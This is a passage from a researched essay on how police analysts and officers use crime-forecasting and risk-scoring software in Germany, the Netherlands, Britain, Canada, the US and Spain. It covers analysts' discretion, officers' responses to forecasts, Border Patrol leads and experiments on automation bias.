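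Sometimes the alerts were plausible but there were too many of them. One analyst once had 20 active at once, which takes only about three new alerts a day if each lasts a week. Patrols could not cover them all, and the analyst had no criteria for choosing between them, so chose at random. Some experienced operators instead tightened the program's criteria for issuing alerts when there were too many and loosened them when there were few. The number of alerts on the map then depended partly on how many patrols were available, so a commander could be wrong to assume that fewer alerts meant a lower risk of burglary.

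### The same kind of software in Berlin and Amsterdam

Berlin's police built their own burglary forecasting system, KrimPro. It divides the city into 4,500 cells, each 400 metres on a side, and scores every cell daily. A cell rated high risk keeps that rating for three days. A central staff section sends colour-coded maps to local police as PDFs.

Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels compared Berlin's use of KrimPro with Amsterdam's use of the Crime Anticipation System in a 2021 article, which Université Laval's *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques* summarises. They chose forces with similar technology but different organisations. In Berlin, local staff had no training in KrimPro, did not understand how it worked and felt strong pressure to follow it, and managers monitored whether they did. Amsterdam's police also insisted that staff use their system, but did not monitor compliance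 in the same way. Intelligence specialists there could choose which crimes to display, and managers expected them to add their own knowledge before writing weekly advice or briefing patrols.

The three researchers called Berlin's system an "algorithmic cage" because it strengthened the force's existing controls, and Amsterdam's an "algorithmic colleague" because it supported professional judgement. They traced the difference to what each force thought made its work legitimate. Berlin's police emphasised rational organisation, while Amsterdam's emphasised the quality of their professionals. In both cities, some staff disputed the software's value.

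The comparison shows that police forces can use similar software under very different working rules. It is weaker evidence that the organisation caused the difference, because the two cities differ in many ways and the systems were not identical. It also partly compares people in different jobs, since Berlin's local police received a finished map, while Amsterdam's intelligence specialists worked with the system every week. Most of Amsterdam's force never saw the software, so it was a "colleague" mainly to the specialists.

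Berlin's forecasts did not remove human judgement either. Egbert and Leese found that someone had to approve each forecast there, as in some other forces, but that person worked centrally. Lorenz (2019), in *The algocracy*, a master's thesis on KrimPro, found that the forecasts standardised the work of the officers who planned police operations, and that the force used rewards and its hierarchy to encourage them to follow the advice. Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021), in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, likewise concluded that the system centralised control. Lorenz worked on the thesis and both articles, so they are not three independent confirmations.

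### Counting crimes in Canada

Canadian analysts had little room for judgement even when they had no forecasting system to check. Sanders and Condon (2017) interviewed 42 crime analysts in eight police services for *Crime analysis and cognitive effects*. The analysts mostly produced weekly crime reports, bulletins and maps. In a field note, one complained that officers supplied the problem and asked analysts to verify it, which made the analysts "query clerks".

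The records systems contributed to this. Their designers had built them to help police supply national crime statistics, which traditionally allow at most four offences per incident. A fifth or sixth offence may not be needed for the statistics but can help an analyst link two crimes. The systems also organised records by incident, whereas analysts often wanted to follow a person. One analyst could count the car thefts between two dates but could not run a query that connected them to the people charged.

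Another analyst wanted to find white men six feet tall with red hair. The system returned everyone who met any of the criteria, not just those who met them all. In a database with 3,000 white men, 1,000 people of that height and 200 people with red hair, the search could return up to 4,200 records, although at most 200 could fit the description. Some analysts built their own databases or brought in computers not connected to the police network. One said analysts spent most of their time accessing the data instead of analysing it. Many also lacked training in important analytic skills and had to learn on the job.

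Management targets also affected analysts' work. Commanders needed figures for CompStat meetings, and one analyst said a manager could always find someone to produce them. Another tracked repeat offenders because their release from custody would raise the division's figures, which her superintendent would then have to explain. She was trying to prevent crime, but the meeting influenced whom she watched. Managers also kept the right to set priorities. Analysts told them what had happened, and managers decided what it meant and what to do.

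Analysts' status mattered too. Ontario required its police services to have crime analysts from 2000 but said little about what they should do. Some services used the job for injured officers or those in trouble, and one such officer called it the "penalty box". A boss asked a civilian analyst whether she was just a data entry clerk.

Sanders and Condon conclude that crime analysis reinforced reactive policing, in which police respond to known offenders and recorded crimes. Their interviews are good evidence of analysts' daily work. The effect on patrols is less certain because the evidence for it is mainly what analysts said about how others used their work, and people who feel undervalued may understate their influence.

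### Professional judgement in two British units

British police told researchers that professional judgement took priority over the software. *From pre-emption to slowness* draws on two case studies, one of a national police unit for extremism and disorder. A team set up there in 2012 collected social media posts about coming protests and other events. The team estimated how many people would attend, where they would gather and what mood they would be in, and looked for words that might signal a threat. A manager described the analysis as one tool among several, and said staff combined it with human sources and years of specialist knowledge.

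The other was Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, which first tested Qlik Sense, a program for analysing and displaying data, in 2016. The force later used it for more than 30 applications, including risk scores for offenders, crime maps and assessments of staff performance. Some officers doubted that the scores were as good as their own knowledge, and managers assured them that the team, not the model, decided whom to prioritise. One officer said the software became more useful once staff accepted that it was only "a tool".

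But the rules gave the software more weight than these assurances suggest. Frontline staff had to record and explain any decision to depart from the model's advice. Managers also traced gaps in the data to individual officers and held them personally responsible. *From pre-emption to slowness* compares the officers to a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for people who take the blame when an automated system fails.

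The article also argues that expertise will erode. If a generation of officers learns the job with software that sets priorities, fewer people will know how to work without it, and a force will have no other way of working to compare it with. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured officers' skills before and after the software arrived. Most of the people quoted are managers or senior officers, so the article is better evidence of how the forces justified their systems than of what analysts had lost.

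### How data scientists use their own discretion

Data scientists make decisions that analysts and officers may never see, such as the score at which a person counts as high risk. Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, interviewed 21 people who worked on algorithms or large data sets for the Dutch police. Most had been in the job for less than two years and had little experience of ordinary police work. Managers often could not explain what they wanted in technical terms, so the data professionals defined the task themselves.

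Fest and colleagues concentrated on the decision about when a system is good enough to test in practice or put into use. Of the 18 people asked about it, 15 considered user satisfaction the most important measure. They also tested accuracy and security, but 12 of the 21 conceded that they usually had no benchmark for an acceptable result. One team kept labelling data until a dashboard turned green. Asked who had decided what counted as green, a team member said that data scientists "just kinda make up" such standards.

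All but one of the interviewees had heard of European guidelines and the Dutch police's own quality framework for big data, but they did not use such documents regularly. Privacy officers and lawyers were available, yet none recalled checking an interpretation of the rules with them before building it into a system.

The data professionals gave four kinds of reasons why they were not fully responsible for the results:

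- About half said that their work did not directly affect citizens.
- Around 85% pointed to managers, colleagues or users who shared the decisions or would catch mistakes.
- Twelve said that a system was still experimental and that they had warned users about errors.
- Some postponed questions of fairness or privacy because the system was unfinished or a deadline was near.

Each reason can be sound, since a prototype that never leaves the laboratory harms nobody and a careful user may well catch a mistake. But one interviewee who said that no one gets shot because of a ranked list then admitted that machine learning "decides what you get to see". Relying on users is also risky, because some of the German and Swiss operators accepted doubtful alerts to avoid blame. If users of a Dutch system did the same, its developer would be counting on them to correct forecasts while they deferred to the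 developer.

Sixteen of the 21 interviewees worked at least partly on tools that support other systems, such as speech-to-text software, and most were not building crime forecasts. Their habits may differ from those of a team responsible for a patrol map. However, the data scientists behind the Crime Anticipation System also made choices at a distance from daily policing, including how to record the time of a burglary. Clearer rules might help, but in a later study of the same police organisation, Donatz-Fest found that new rules, procedures and posts could both support and hinder responsible use of algorithms.

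### Four kinds of control

The table compares the forces on four kinds of control over the forecast. It includes Canada because the position of analysts there shows what can happen without a forecasting system.

| Force | Who could change the model | Who could suppress a forecast | Who informed commanders | Whose decisions left a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRECOBS forces | The vendor; experienced operators could adjust the alert criteria | Operators; planners could also decline to act | Operators, by memo | Operators, especially when they rejected an alert |
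| Berlin | The force, which built the system | Central staff; local police had little freedom | Central staff, by map | Local police, whose compliance managers monitored |
| Amsterdam | Police data scientists; specialists could select crime types | Intelligence specialists | Intelligence specialists, in reports and briefings | Users of the system, though without checks on compliance |
| Avon and Somerset | Officers supplied the data but did not control the scoring | Teams and frontline staff, who had to explain why | The software, which fed results to teams continuously | Officers who disagreed or left gaps in the data |
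| Canada | No forecasting model; some analysts built their own databases | Managers, who set the priorities | Analysts, with figures that managers interpreted | Police who recorded incidents; much of the analysts' work stayed invisible |

Analysts who can suppress a forecast still have little influence if they lack access to commanders. PRECOBS operators could stop an alert, but once they had emailed one, planners decided what to do with it. One operator rang colleagues to remind them of new alerts and described himself as their "guilty conscience". Amsterdam's specialists had more influence because they presented the advice themselves and could explain it.

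If operators can accept a forecast with one click but must write a reason to reject it, busy operators also have an incentive to accept, even when they are formally free to do either. A force could reduce this pressure by asking for a short reason in both cases, though this would add paperwork.

*The Organization in the Loop*, a book chapter that compares German crime forecasting with hospitals, argues that organisations both enable and restrict what algorithms do. A person who approves the output counts as a "human in the loop" even if they cannot see the reasons for a forecast, have no time to check it or cannot reject it without risk.

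### Does software deskill analysts or give them authority?

Researchers give two rival accounts of how forecasting software affects analysts. In the first, the software takes over the skilled part of the job and leaves people to check its results. Egbert and Leese cite research on other automated systems in which operators' awareness and skills declined as the machine did more. PRECOBS fits this account because it finds the pattern, chooses the area and leaves the operator a yes-or-no decision. Berlin's local planners also lost some freedom to make their own assessments.

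According to the second account, forecasts create a need for someone to explain them, and that person gains influence. The Dutch officers who came to advise management are the clearest example, and Amsterdam's specialists had a similar role. The data professionals interviewed by Fest and colleagues also gained authority, often because managers understood little of the technology.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because skill and authority can change in opposite directions. Lorenz argued that professionals in an organisation like Berlin's face more control from above but also need better analytical and reflective skills, since someone must judge the automated advice. An operator may do less original analysis than before and still make the final decision about what reaches patrols. Canadian analysts who could build a relational database had little say in how police used it.

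Deskilling is more likely where the software is used to answer one narrow question, a central unit distributes the result and staff must justify any departure from it. Analysts are more likely to gain authority where commanders want explanations as well as maps, cannot easily get them elsewhere and let analysts choose the question or bring their own data. These conditions fit the cases, but the evidence comes from a handful of forces that researchers studied in different ways.

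The effect of software also depends on the skills and roles staff had before it arrived. Software cannot destroy expertise that a force never developed. The Canadian analysts' complaints about routine work had little to do with forecasting, and the Dutch officers who gained influence had previously looked up facts for colleagues. None of these studies was a fair test, which would follow the same analysts for several years, measure how well they find crime patterns without the software, and record how often commanders take their advice.

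### Data platforms and newer AI tools

Newer products do more than forecast where crime will happen. Denmark's police use POL-INTEL, a local version of the American company Palantir's Gotham platform. It combines data from separate sources, which could spare analysts much of the searching that frustrated the Canadians. But Björn Karlsson, who wrote his doctoral thesis on POL-INTEL, found that the promised effects and new ways of working rarely came about in full.

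Galis, Gundhus and Vradis (2025), in *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing*, wrote that "very little" was known about how police adopt big data and with what consequences. Their book includes research on Denmark, Norway, Sweden, the Baltic states and Britain. Police forces' own accounts of new AI are a poor substitute for such research. The Dutch police academy, Politieacademie, describes an AI tool that police developed with forensic scientists after gaining access to millions of messages on the encrypted service EncroChat. At an event, an investigator said they could not have processed so much data without algorithms, and another speaker called human judgement of the output crucial. The academy's account supports the case for using software to sort messages, but it does not measure what the tool missed or how it changed analysts' work, and it concerns criminal investigations rather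 than forecasts.

Language models raise the same questions about control. An analyst could ask one to search thousands of incident narratives for a common method, a task the Canadian records systems handled badly. A commander could also ask the model directly, bypassing the analyst, much as teams in Avon and Somerset could consult Qlik Sense themselves. To find out which happens, researchers would need to compare the questions analysts and commanders ask, and record how often analysts check the answers against the original reports and what errors they find.

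## What patrol officers do with forecasts

Analysts have little control over how patrol officers use a forecast. A few researchers have ridden along with officers to observe this, but most have relied on interviews, in which officers may leave out or misreport what they did.

### Patrolling small cells in Philadelphia

During the Philadelphia trial, which found no statistically significant effect on crime, eight researchers rode in the cars that districts had assigned to the flagged cells. In *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher analysed the researchers' 101 sets of field notes, most of them from the property crime phase. They wanted to know how the forecasts fitted with officers' craft, the knowledge, skill and judgement acquired through daily work.

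Many officers thought the forecasts were inaccurate. One complained that the software had dropped a cell from the map shortly before a homicide there. Two others said it had sent them to roughly the same cells three nights in a row, although no violent crime happened there. They also described a recent homicide one block outside a flagged cell. They expected more shootings nearby, but the software did not move the cells towards the scene.

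Research on repeat shootings supports the pair's expectation, and HunchLab, the software in the trial, took repeat crimes into account. But the software flagged only three cells per district, so the risk near the homicide could have risen without that block being flagged. The researchers also did not check the pair's memory of the cells against HunchLab's output.

Crimes were so rare in the cells that Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no officer who had come across a crime of the forecast type in progress. They suspected that one or two such successes would not have changed many officers' minds, because some thought the whole task impossible, including one who said that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life."

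Other officers wanted to choose the cells themselves. A supervisor invited the researchers to look at the district's own crime maps to "see where crime really happens", although HunchLab used the same crime data. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers accepted the district's maps because they only described past crime and left the interpretation to the reader. The maps also did not require anyone to change their patrols. If that was the main reason officers accepted them, they would have objected just as strongly to spending a shift in three cells from an ordinary crime map.

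Officers became angriest about the calls they could not answer. The dedicated cars were exempt from calls outside their areas, and the department had received no extra cars for the trial, so colleagues had to answer those calls. One observer wrote that a crew "got more and more angry about the project with each passing call". Some officers also worried that a colleague in danger would not get help in time.

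The rules allowed officers to help colleagues who asked for backup, but this was not clear to them early in the trial. Better briefings could have solved that problem, but not the shortage of cars. One supervisor said that a senior officer had promised cars and overtime that never came. Ratcliffe and colleagues describe the result as a conflict between the obligations to obey an assignment, protect fellow officers and do one's share of the work, all of which are part of police culture.

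The forecasts also helped officers with their craft. One officer who had worked in her district for years discovered streets she had never patrolled. Others had more time to talk to residents, who sometimes told them about recent crimes. Several officers regarded this as productive police work, even though the software was not designed for it.

Officers still decided for themselves which behaviour to act on in the areas the software flagged. One December evening, an observer watched a crew patrol cells where HunchLab had forecast violent crime, which meant shootings, robberies, serious assaults and homicides. The officers told a woman to stop begging outside a shop and recorded her identity card for a pedestrian stop form. Later they sent about half a dozen children who were playing in the street indoors because of a curfew. The observer thought this might protect the children from traffic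 or stray gunfire, but noted that some people could see it as harassment.

Observers can record what officers do as well as what they say, but officers may behave differently with a researcher in the back seat. The department had already taken part in several large experiments, and some of the resentment may have come from being in another one.

### Doubt and partial acceptance in Britain

For *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed 40 members of four British police organisations, including frontline officers, analysts and software developers. A chief inspector who had helped develop forecasting software wanted it to guide patrols much as Uber's app guides drivers. When an officer was near a hot spot, their phone would alert them and offer a task, such as 20 minutes of foot patrol, which they would accept by tapping the screen.

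The chief inspector expected officers to resist and planned to turn the work into a game. Officers would score a point for arriving at a hot spot and another for completing a task there, such as calling at a shop with a history of robberies. Managers would publish the scores and praise the top scorers. The chief inspector said officers liked to drive towards city centres on fast roads, so they missed the hot spots on side roads.

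Many officers who had used forecasting software were sceptical, and some said it told them what they already knew. A detective inspector had tried a tool for domestic violence, and it recommended people and places that she already expected to be involved. A police captain in Los Angeles told the sociologist Sarah Brayne that patrol officers there made similar objections. A typical reply, according to the captain as quoted by Ratcliffe and colleagues, was "I've been working here 10 years!"

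An obvious forecast can still be accurate, because places with lasting crime problems are both well known and likely to have more crime. People who see a forecast can also easily feel that they knew it all along. The Nottinghamshire officers who marked hot spots on maps knew much more about home burglary than about vehicle crime. A force could find out what its officers already know by asking them, before they see the forecast, to mark the places they expect to be risky.

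Other officers distrusted the data. They pointed out that young Black men are overrepresented in stop and search records, and that "hotspots get hotter", as one officer put it, because patrols add to the data used for later forecasts.

Several interviewees concluded that officers should have the final say. The head of a digital policing unit planned to train them not to treat hot spots as "gospel". Officers could then reject a forecast based on a recording error. Their discretion is a less convincing remedy for bias, because officers used the same discretion in the earlier decisions that produced the biased records.

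Officers who doubt the data can still have reasons to make some use of the software. It may occasionally add to what they know, and rejecting it openly could lead to a dispute with the senior officers who support it. Some told Sandhu and Fussey that they would switch it on but rarely follow its guidance, while others said they would turn it off. If officers switch it on but rarely follow it, the force's records could show wide use of software that has little influence on patrols.

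These statements describe what officers intended to do. Sandhu and Fussey did not compare them with patrol records, and officers may have exaggerated their independence or followed the software more once their scores were public. Kent Police, which had taken part in the accuracy contest, did not renew its PredPol licence. The researchers present this as an early sign of police opposition, but a force can drop a product for many reasons, including its price.

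### How an English force uses reoffending scores

For the exploratory study *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven staff at one mid-sized English force who used its reoffending scores. They included a chief inspector, a neighbourhood sergeant and two offender managers, who supervise people likely to reoffend.

Since 2016 the force has calculated a score for every suspect and convicted offender in its database:

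score = risk of reoffending × total harm of past offences

Each person's score is their risk multiplied by their harm total. A decision tree, which sorts people into groups by a series of questions, estimates the risk from the number, type and timing of their offences in the past two years. The harm total covers their whole criminal career, with 100 points for a murder and 40 for a burglary, so three burglaries count for more than one murder. Someone with three burglaries and a risk of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 120, or 60. Someone with a single murder long ago and a risk of 0.1 scores 10.

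The force used to set priorities by type of crime, but with the scores it can give a minor offence high priority because of who the suspect is. A manager explained that police might look for someone wanted for shoplifting because the person was "a really nasty individual". The victim of another shoplifter would then wait longer, even though the offence was the same.

Officers filter the list by area, age, type of offence or recent release from prison before they use it, and can sort it by how much of a person's harm score is recent. They usually already know the names at the top, so the score mostly confirms their opinion. When they do not know a name, they open the case files to find out what raised the score.

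This check sometimes uncovers a mistake. One woman appeared on a most-wanted list after police had arrested her and many others in a murder inquiry. They never charged her, and the score was supposed to count only convictions and cases still before the courts. The chief inspector's team removed her from the list. An offender manager said a single tick box determined whether the database listed someone as a suspect or a witness.

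The scores can also alert officers to a danger they have missed. In one case, police attended a threat between two brothers after a neighbour called. A high score then led a colleague to read the history of the brother who had made the threat. The chief inspector concluded that this brother might use a knife, and police put stronger safeguards in place. In another case, a woman received threats by post and was later stabbed. The scores gave little warning because there was no earlier offending to count.

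Officers discount a score when it comes mainly from old offences and nothing seems to be happening now. They also keep priorities that the scores do not measure. The neighbourhood sergeant said residents cared about street drug use and constant minor offending in the town centre, neither of which produced high scores.

Time is often the main limit on what police can do with forecasts. The software ranked thousands of people, and the chief inspector expected new names at the top of the list every week or two, but working with one person takes three to six months. The chief inspector therefore tried to manage only the top one or two. There was no policy on whether to drop someone for a new name, so the chief inspector relied on "gut instinct" to decide.

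The score also does not determine what happens to those people. Officers can arrange help with housing or addiction, prioritise an arrest, or ask a court to ban someone from an area. Marciniak warns that when social services are short of money, officers may have little to offer except arrests and restrictions. All seven interviewees were keen users recommended by a manager, so their accounts probably show more careful use of the scores than was typical of the force.

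### Blame and monitoring

The scores help officers avoid overlooking a dangerous person but also expose them to blame. The chief inspector feared that after a serious incident someone would say of the warning, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Officers therefore wanted proof that they had looked at a high score, even when they decided to do nothing. Like the German and Swiss operators who accepted doubtful alerts, they risked more by ignoring a warning than by acting on one.

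Software can also show managers what officers do. Marciniak cites research on American patrol programs that direct officers to flagged areas and record their movements. The English force's system tracked workloads and how much each person used the software, though managers did not use the risk scores to measure performance.

Monitoring makes it harder for officers to ignore a forecast unnoticed, but it does not ensure that they take it seriously. Under the British points scheme, an officer could drive to the hot spot, tap the screen, briefly visit the shop and leave, and the system would record full compliance. Marciniak also cites studies, including work by Brayne and Angèle Christin, in which officers' doubts about the software led to resistance. If a force responds to resistance by counting visits, officers may make more visits without patrolling any better.

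### Border Patrol leads and local traffic stops

Police officers can also act on forecasts from other agencies, such as the leads on drivers that the US Border Patrol sends them. These leads identify people who may be carrying drugs, money or people illegally, so they concern hidden offences that may already be under way as well as future ones.

*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) is an Associated Press report based on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of records. It describes how roadside cameras read number plates and an algorithm flags vehicles according to their origin, destination and route. Border Patrol agents can then ask local police to stop a flagged vehicle. Police call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because the officer gives a traffic violation as the reason and conceals the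 tip.

Cox (2026) named the units involved as Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, the original 404 Media report on the agency's use of financial data. Cox identified one team in the Spokane sector, on the Canadian border, and another in the Laredo sector, on the Mexican border.

In May 2026 a sergeant in the Montana Highway Patrol stopped a man driving home to Wisconsin and told him his number plate was partly obstructed. The driver later received a Border Patrol document through his criminal case and shared it with Cox. In it, a Spokane agent explained how he had prompted the stop. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, the agent had noticed financial activity "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", checked the driver's criminal history and sent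 the information to the sergeant.

Police charged the man with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. He told Cox that he worked on a licensed cannabis farm in California and had picked up the marijuana there. The lead was correct in that the car contained drugs, but one case does not show how often such leads are right. The agency refused to say which financial activity it monitors or whether it obtains warrants.

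The other evidence on accuracy is contradictory. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the number plate program found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no successful stop based on travel patterns alone. A Texas deputy who had searched a car at the Border Patrol's request and found nothing said, "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Nobody has published the figures for leads, stops and finds that would settle the matter.

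A former official compared the system with what Border Patrol agents used to do themselves. An agent on the road had a hunch about a vehicle, found a legal reason to stop it, such as speeding, and questioned the driver. Now an algorithm and a distant agent flag a vehicle as suspicious, and a local officer finds the legal reason to stop it and questions the driver.

The local officer is legally responsible for the stop. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a stop for a genuine traffic violation is constitutional whatever the officer's motive. The officer therefore has to justify the stop by what happened on the road, and a court can uphold it without examining why an agent chose that car. A deputy in Texas testified that the state's traffic code contains "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

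A deputy searched the car of Alek Schott, who had drawn the Border Patrol's attention by driving from Houston to a town near the Mexican border and returning after one night. Deputies held Schott by the road for more than an hour. His lawyers at the Institute for Justice say the deputy made up the claim that Schott had drifted between lanes. Their lawsuit, filed in June 2023, names the deputy, two other people and the county as defendants, but not the Border Patrol.

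The deputy has to defend a stop he did not initiate, and he seems to have known little about how the agents chose the car. He testified that they watched travel patterns and had "a lot of toys". In his reports of such stops, he usually wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge", which implies a tip without identifying its sender. If a defence lawyer does not learn of the tip, nobody asks the agent to justify it.

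Local officers still make important decisions when another agency chooses which vehicle to stop. In Kingsville, Texas, the Border Patrol asked a local officer to stop a delivery driver, and the officer pulled him over for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The search found no contraband, but the officer arrested the driver on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges, and the employer estimated that the case had cost $20,000 in legal fees.

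Border Patrol's parent agency says strict policies, federal law and constitutional protections govern its use of number plate readers. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Cox that people cannot trust such systems if they cannot review them. Secrecy also weakens the agency's own defence, because outsiders cannot confirm that the leads are accurate or that agents follow the rules.

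### Telling four responses apart

An officer can respond to a forecast in at least four ways, and the usual records do not distinguish them well. The best evidence would come from a trial that compares forecast cells shown to officers with forecast cells hidden from them, as in Pittsburgh.

| Response | What the officer does | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | Goes to a place or person because of the forecast | Officers spend more time in visible cells than in hidden ones and do what the plan asks |
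| Ignore | Works as if there were no forecast | Officers spend the same time in both, and do not report following the forecast |
| Follow for appearance's sake | Logs a visit or opens the app, but does little more | The log shows compliance, while location data or observers show very short or idle visits |
| Use as justification | Does what they already intended and cites the forecast | Officers stop the same people with or without a flag, but cite the forecast when there is one |

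Suppose officers make 60 stops in cells where the forecast flag is hidden from them and 60 in cells where they can see it, and cite the forecast in 40 reports from the visible cells. The forecast has probably given them a reason to write down without changing how many people they stop. If they instead make 90 stops in the visible cells, seeing the flags has probably led to about 30 more stops. A researcher would also need to compare who the officers stopped, because the same total can include different people.

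It is harder to tell whether a forecast changed a single decision. French police reportedly cited PAVED's hot spots to prosecutors when they wanted identity checks there, but they may have wanted the checks even without the forecast. Researchers could tell the difference if officers wrote down their plans before seeing a forecast, though officers who knew the purpose might change what they wrote. Records of how often people override software do not solve this problem, because an officer who had independently reached the same conclusion as the forecast would not override it.

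When local officers act on the Border Patrol's leads, they do the reverse of the last response in the table. They follow a forecast and cite a traffic violation as the justification. A researcher who read only the police report would count the Montana stop as the sergeant's own decision, based on an obstructed number plate.

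## Experiments and records on accepting or overriding the software

Police forces seldom record what an officer thought before seeing a forecast, so their records rarely show whether an officer who accepted the forecast agreed with it or deferred to it. Much of the evidence on this has to come from experiments.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective acceptance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers have documented it in aviation and health care, where people followed an automated instruction even when other information in front of them showed it was wrong. If officers have this bias, asking them to check the software adds little protection, because they will approve mistakes they would have noticed when working alone.

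Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. People reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. Some of the Philadelphia officers who complained that HunchLab had missed a homicide may have reacted this way. Officers who react this way avoid some of the software's errors but also reject good advice, so their decisions can be worse than if they had always followed the software.

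In selective acceptance, people follow advice that fits what they already believe and discount the rest. Suppose the software wrongly rates 100 people as dangerous, and an officer working alone would have made the same mistake about 40 of them. The officer may correct the other 60 ratings but will approve those 40. Shared mistakes are likely when the software was trained on records that officers wrote.

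### Dutch officers and the escape route

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *'Just like I thought'* (2023), tested whether Dutch officers were more prone to automation bias or to selective acceptance, which they call confirmation bias. In 2021, four local police departments sent the study's survey to about 400 officers with street experience, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios, giving 294 responses.

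The scenarios described a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the suspects were escaping, and the officer had to choose one of two positions from which to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, forecast the escape routes and recommended a position.

Officers had told the researchers beforehand that cash machine robbers almost always flee by motorway in fast cars. In that scenario, the position near the motorway therefore matched professional judgement and the other position contradicted it. The survey software randomly selected which position the system recommended and whether the recommendation came with an explanation. The explanation for the motorway position was that robbers often flee by motorway. The explanation for the other position was that it would stop the suspects from escaping into the next town.

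Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages.

| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matched professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Contradicted it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

After adjusting for repeated answers from the same officer, Selten and colleagues estimated that a match raised trust by 0.38 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.62). Their estimate for explanations was an increase of 0.13 points (−0.13 to 0.40), which was not statistically significant but does not rule out an effect as large as that of a match.

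In the abstract, the researchers conclude that officers "trust and follow" recommendations that agree with their judgement. The evidence on trust is stronger than the evidence on following. Each extra point of trust in a recommendation was associated with about 28% higher odds of choosing the recommended position (p = 0.045). At that rate, the 0.38-point rise in trust when a recommendation matched an officer's judgement would increase the share who follow it from, say, 60% to 62%. A match may also affect the choice in ways that the trust scale does not capture.

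Officers still gave the contradictory recommendations an average trust rating of about 4.9, well above the middle of the scale, so their preference for advice they agreed with was fairly mild.

The researchers decided in advance which position matched professional judgement instead of asking each officer to choose one before seeing the recommendation. Some officers presumably disagreed with that position, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so the results cannot show whether the officers' trust was justified. The officers were under no time pressure and would not be held accountable if a suspect escaped.

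Selten and colleagues concluded that officers can correct a faulty system when its advice conflicts with what they know, but will probably miss errors that agree with their own biases. They also concluded that, for the same reason, a carefully designed system may fail to change an officer's biased decision. They cite an earlier experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which public decision-makers were also more willing to trust algorithmic advice that matched their stereotypes.

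### Explanations and changes of mind

A later Dutch experiment, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), measured how often people dropped their own choice of crime hot spot for an AI assistant's. Participants chose a hot spot, saw the AI's choice and then gave a final answer. The researchers recruited 12 people aged 65 to 70 who had retired from the Dutch police within the past five years, mostly from senior posts, and compared them with members of the public. Serving officers were reluctant to take part because of discussions about the EU's AI Act.

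Combining written and visual explanations increased the retired officers' trust in the AI but did not improve their decisions. No type of explanation helped people trust the system when it deserved trust and doubt it when it did not. These results are tentative because the study had only 12 former officers, divided between several types of explanation. But its design improves on the earlier experiment by recording each person's own answer first.

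Explanations seem to have more effect on the public. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, the second with 1,005 people, and found that explanations of any kind increased citizens' trust. They suggest that people may simply appreciate the authorities' effort to explain. If so, greater trust doesn't show that anyone has checked the advice. Selten and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which explanations led users to follow incorrect recommendations.

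Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) write in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* that an ideal explanation would give an officer grounds to follow a recommendation, reject it or check it against another source. They argue that whether it succeeds depends on the officer, the task and the organisation as well as on the explanation.

### How Spanish police grade the risk of partner violence

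Experiments involve a few hundred choices at most, but police in Spain have made millions of real ones with VioGén, the system they use to grade the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. It has operated since 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments for some 831,500 women, according to the Interior Ministry's current rules, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025).

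When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a questionnaire, which the rules forbid handing to the victim. The officer is supposed to compare her account with other sources, such as witnesses and documents, and to mark as few items as possible "not known". The version introduced in 2019 had 35 indicators, such as threats, weapons, jealousy and the man's mental health. The software adds up the weights of the indicators present and converts the total into a grade.

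Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the thresholds for an earlier version. A total of up to 9.4, out of a possible 77, meant "not appreciated", the lowest grade. Above that, the risk was low up to 21.9, medium up to 34.7, high up to 45.3 and extreme beyond. The developers chose these thresholds partly so that few women who would be attacked again received the lowest grade. They also wanted the number of women in each grade to suit the resources available for protection. An officer who accepts a grade therefore also accepts an earlier decision about how much protection the police can provide.

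The grade determines how police protect the woman. In the lowest grades, officers discreetly check on her from time to time. In the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her home, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officers reassess her periodically with a second form. Current rules require this within 72 hours if the risk is extreme, a week if it is high and 30 days if it is medium. For low risk, officers have 60 or 90 days, depending on whether a court order is in force.

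Officers may raise the software's grade if they see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover, but they may not lower it. This protects women when an officer would give a case a lower grade than the software does.

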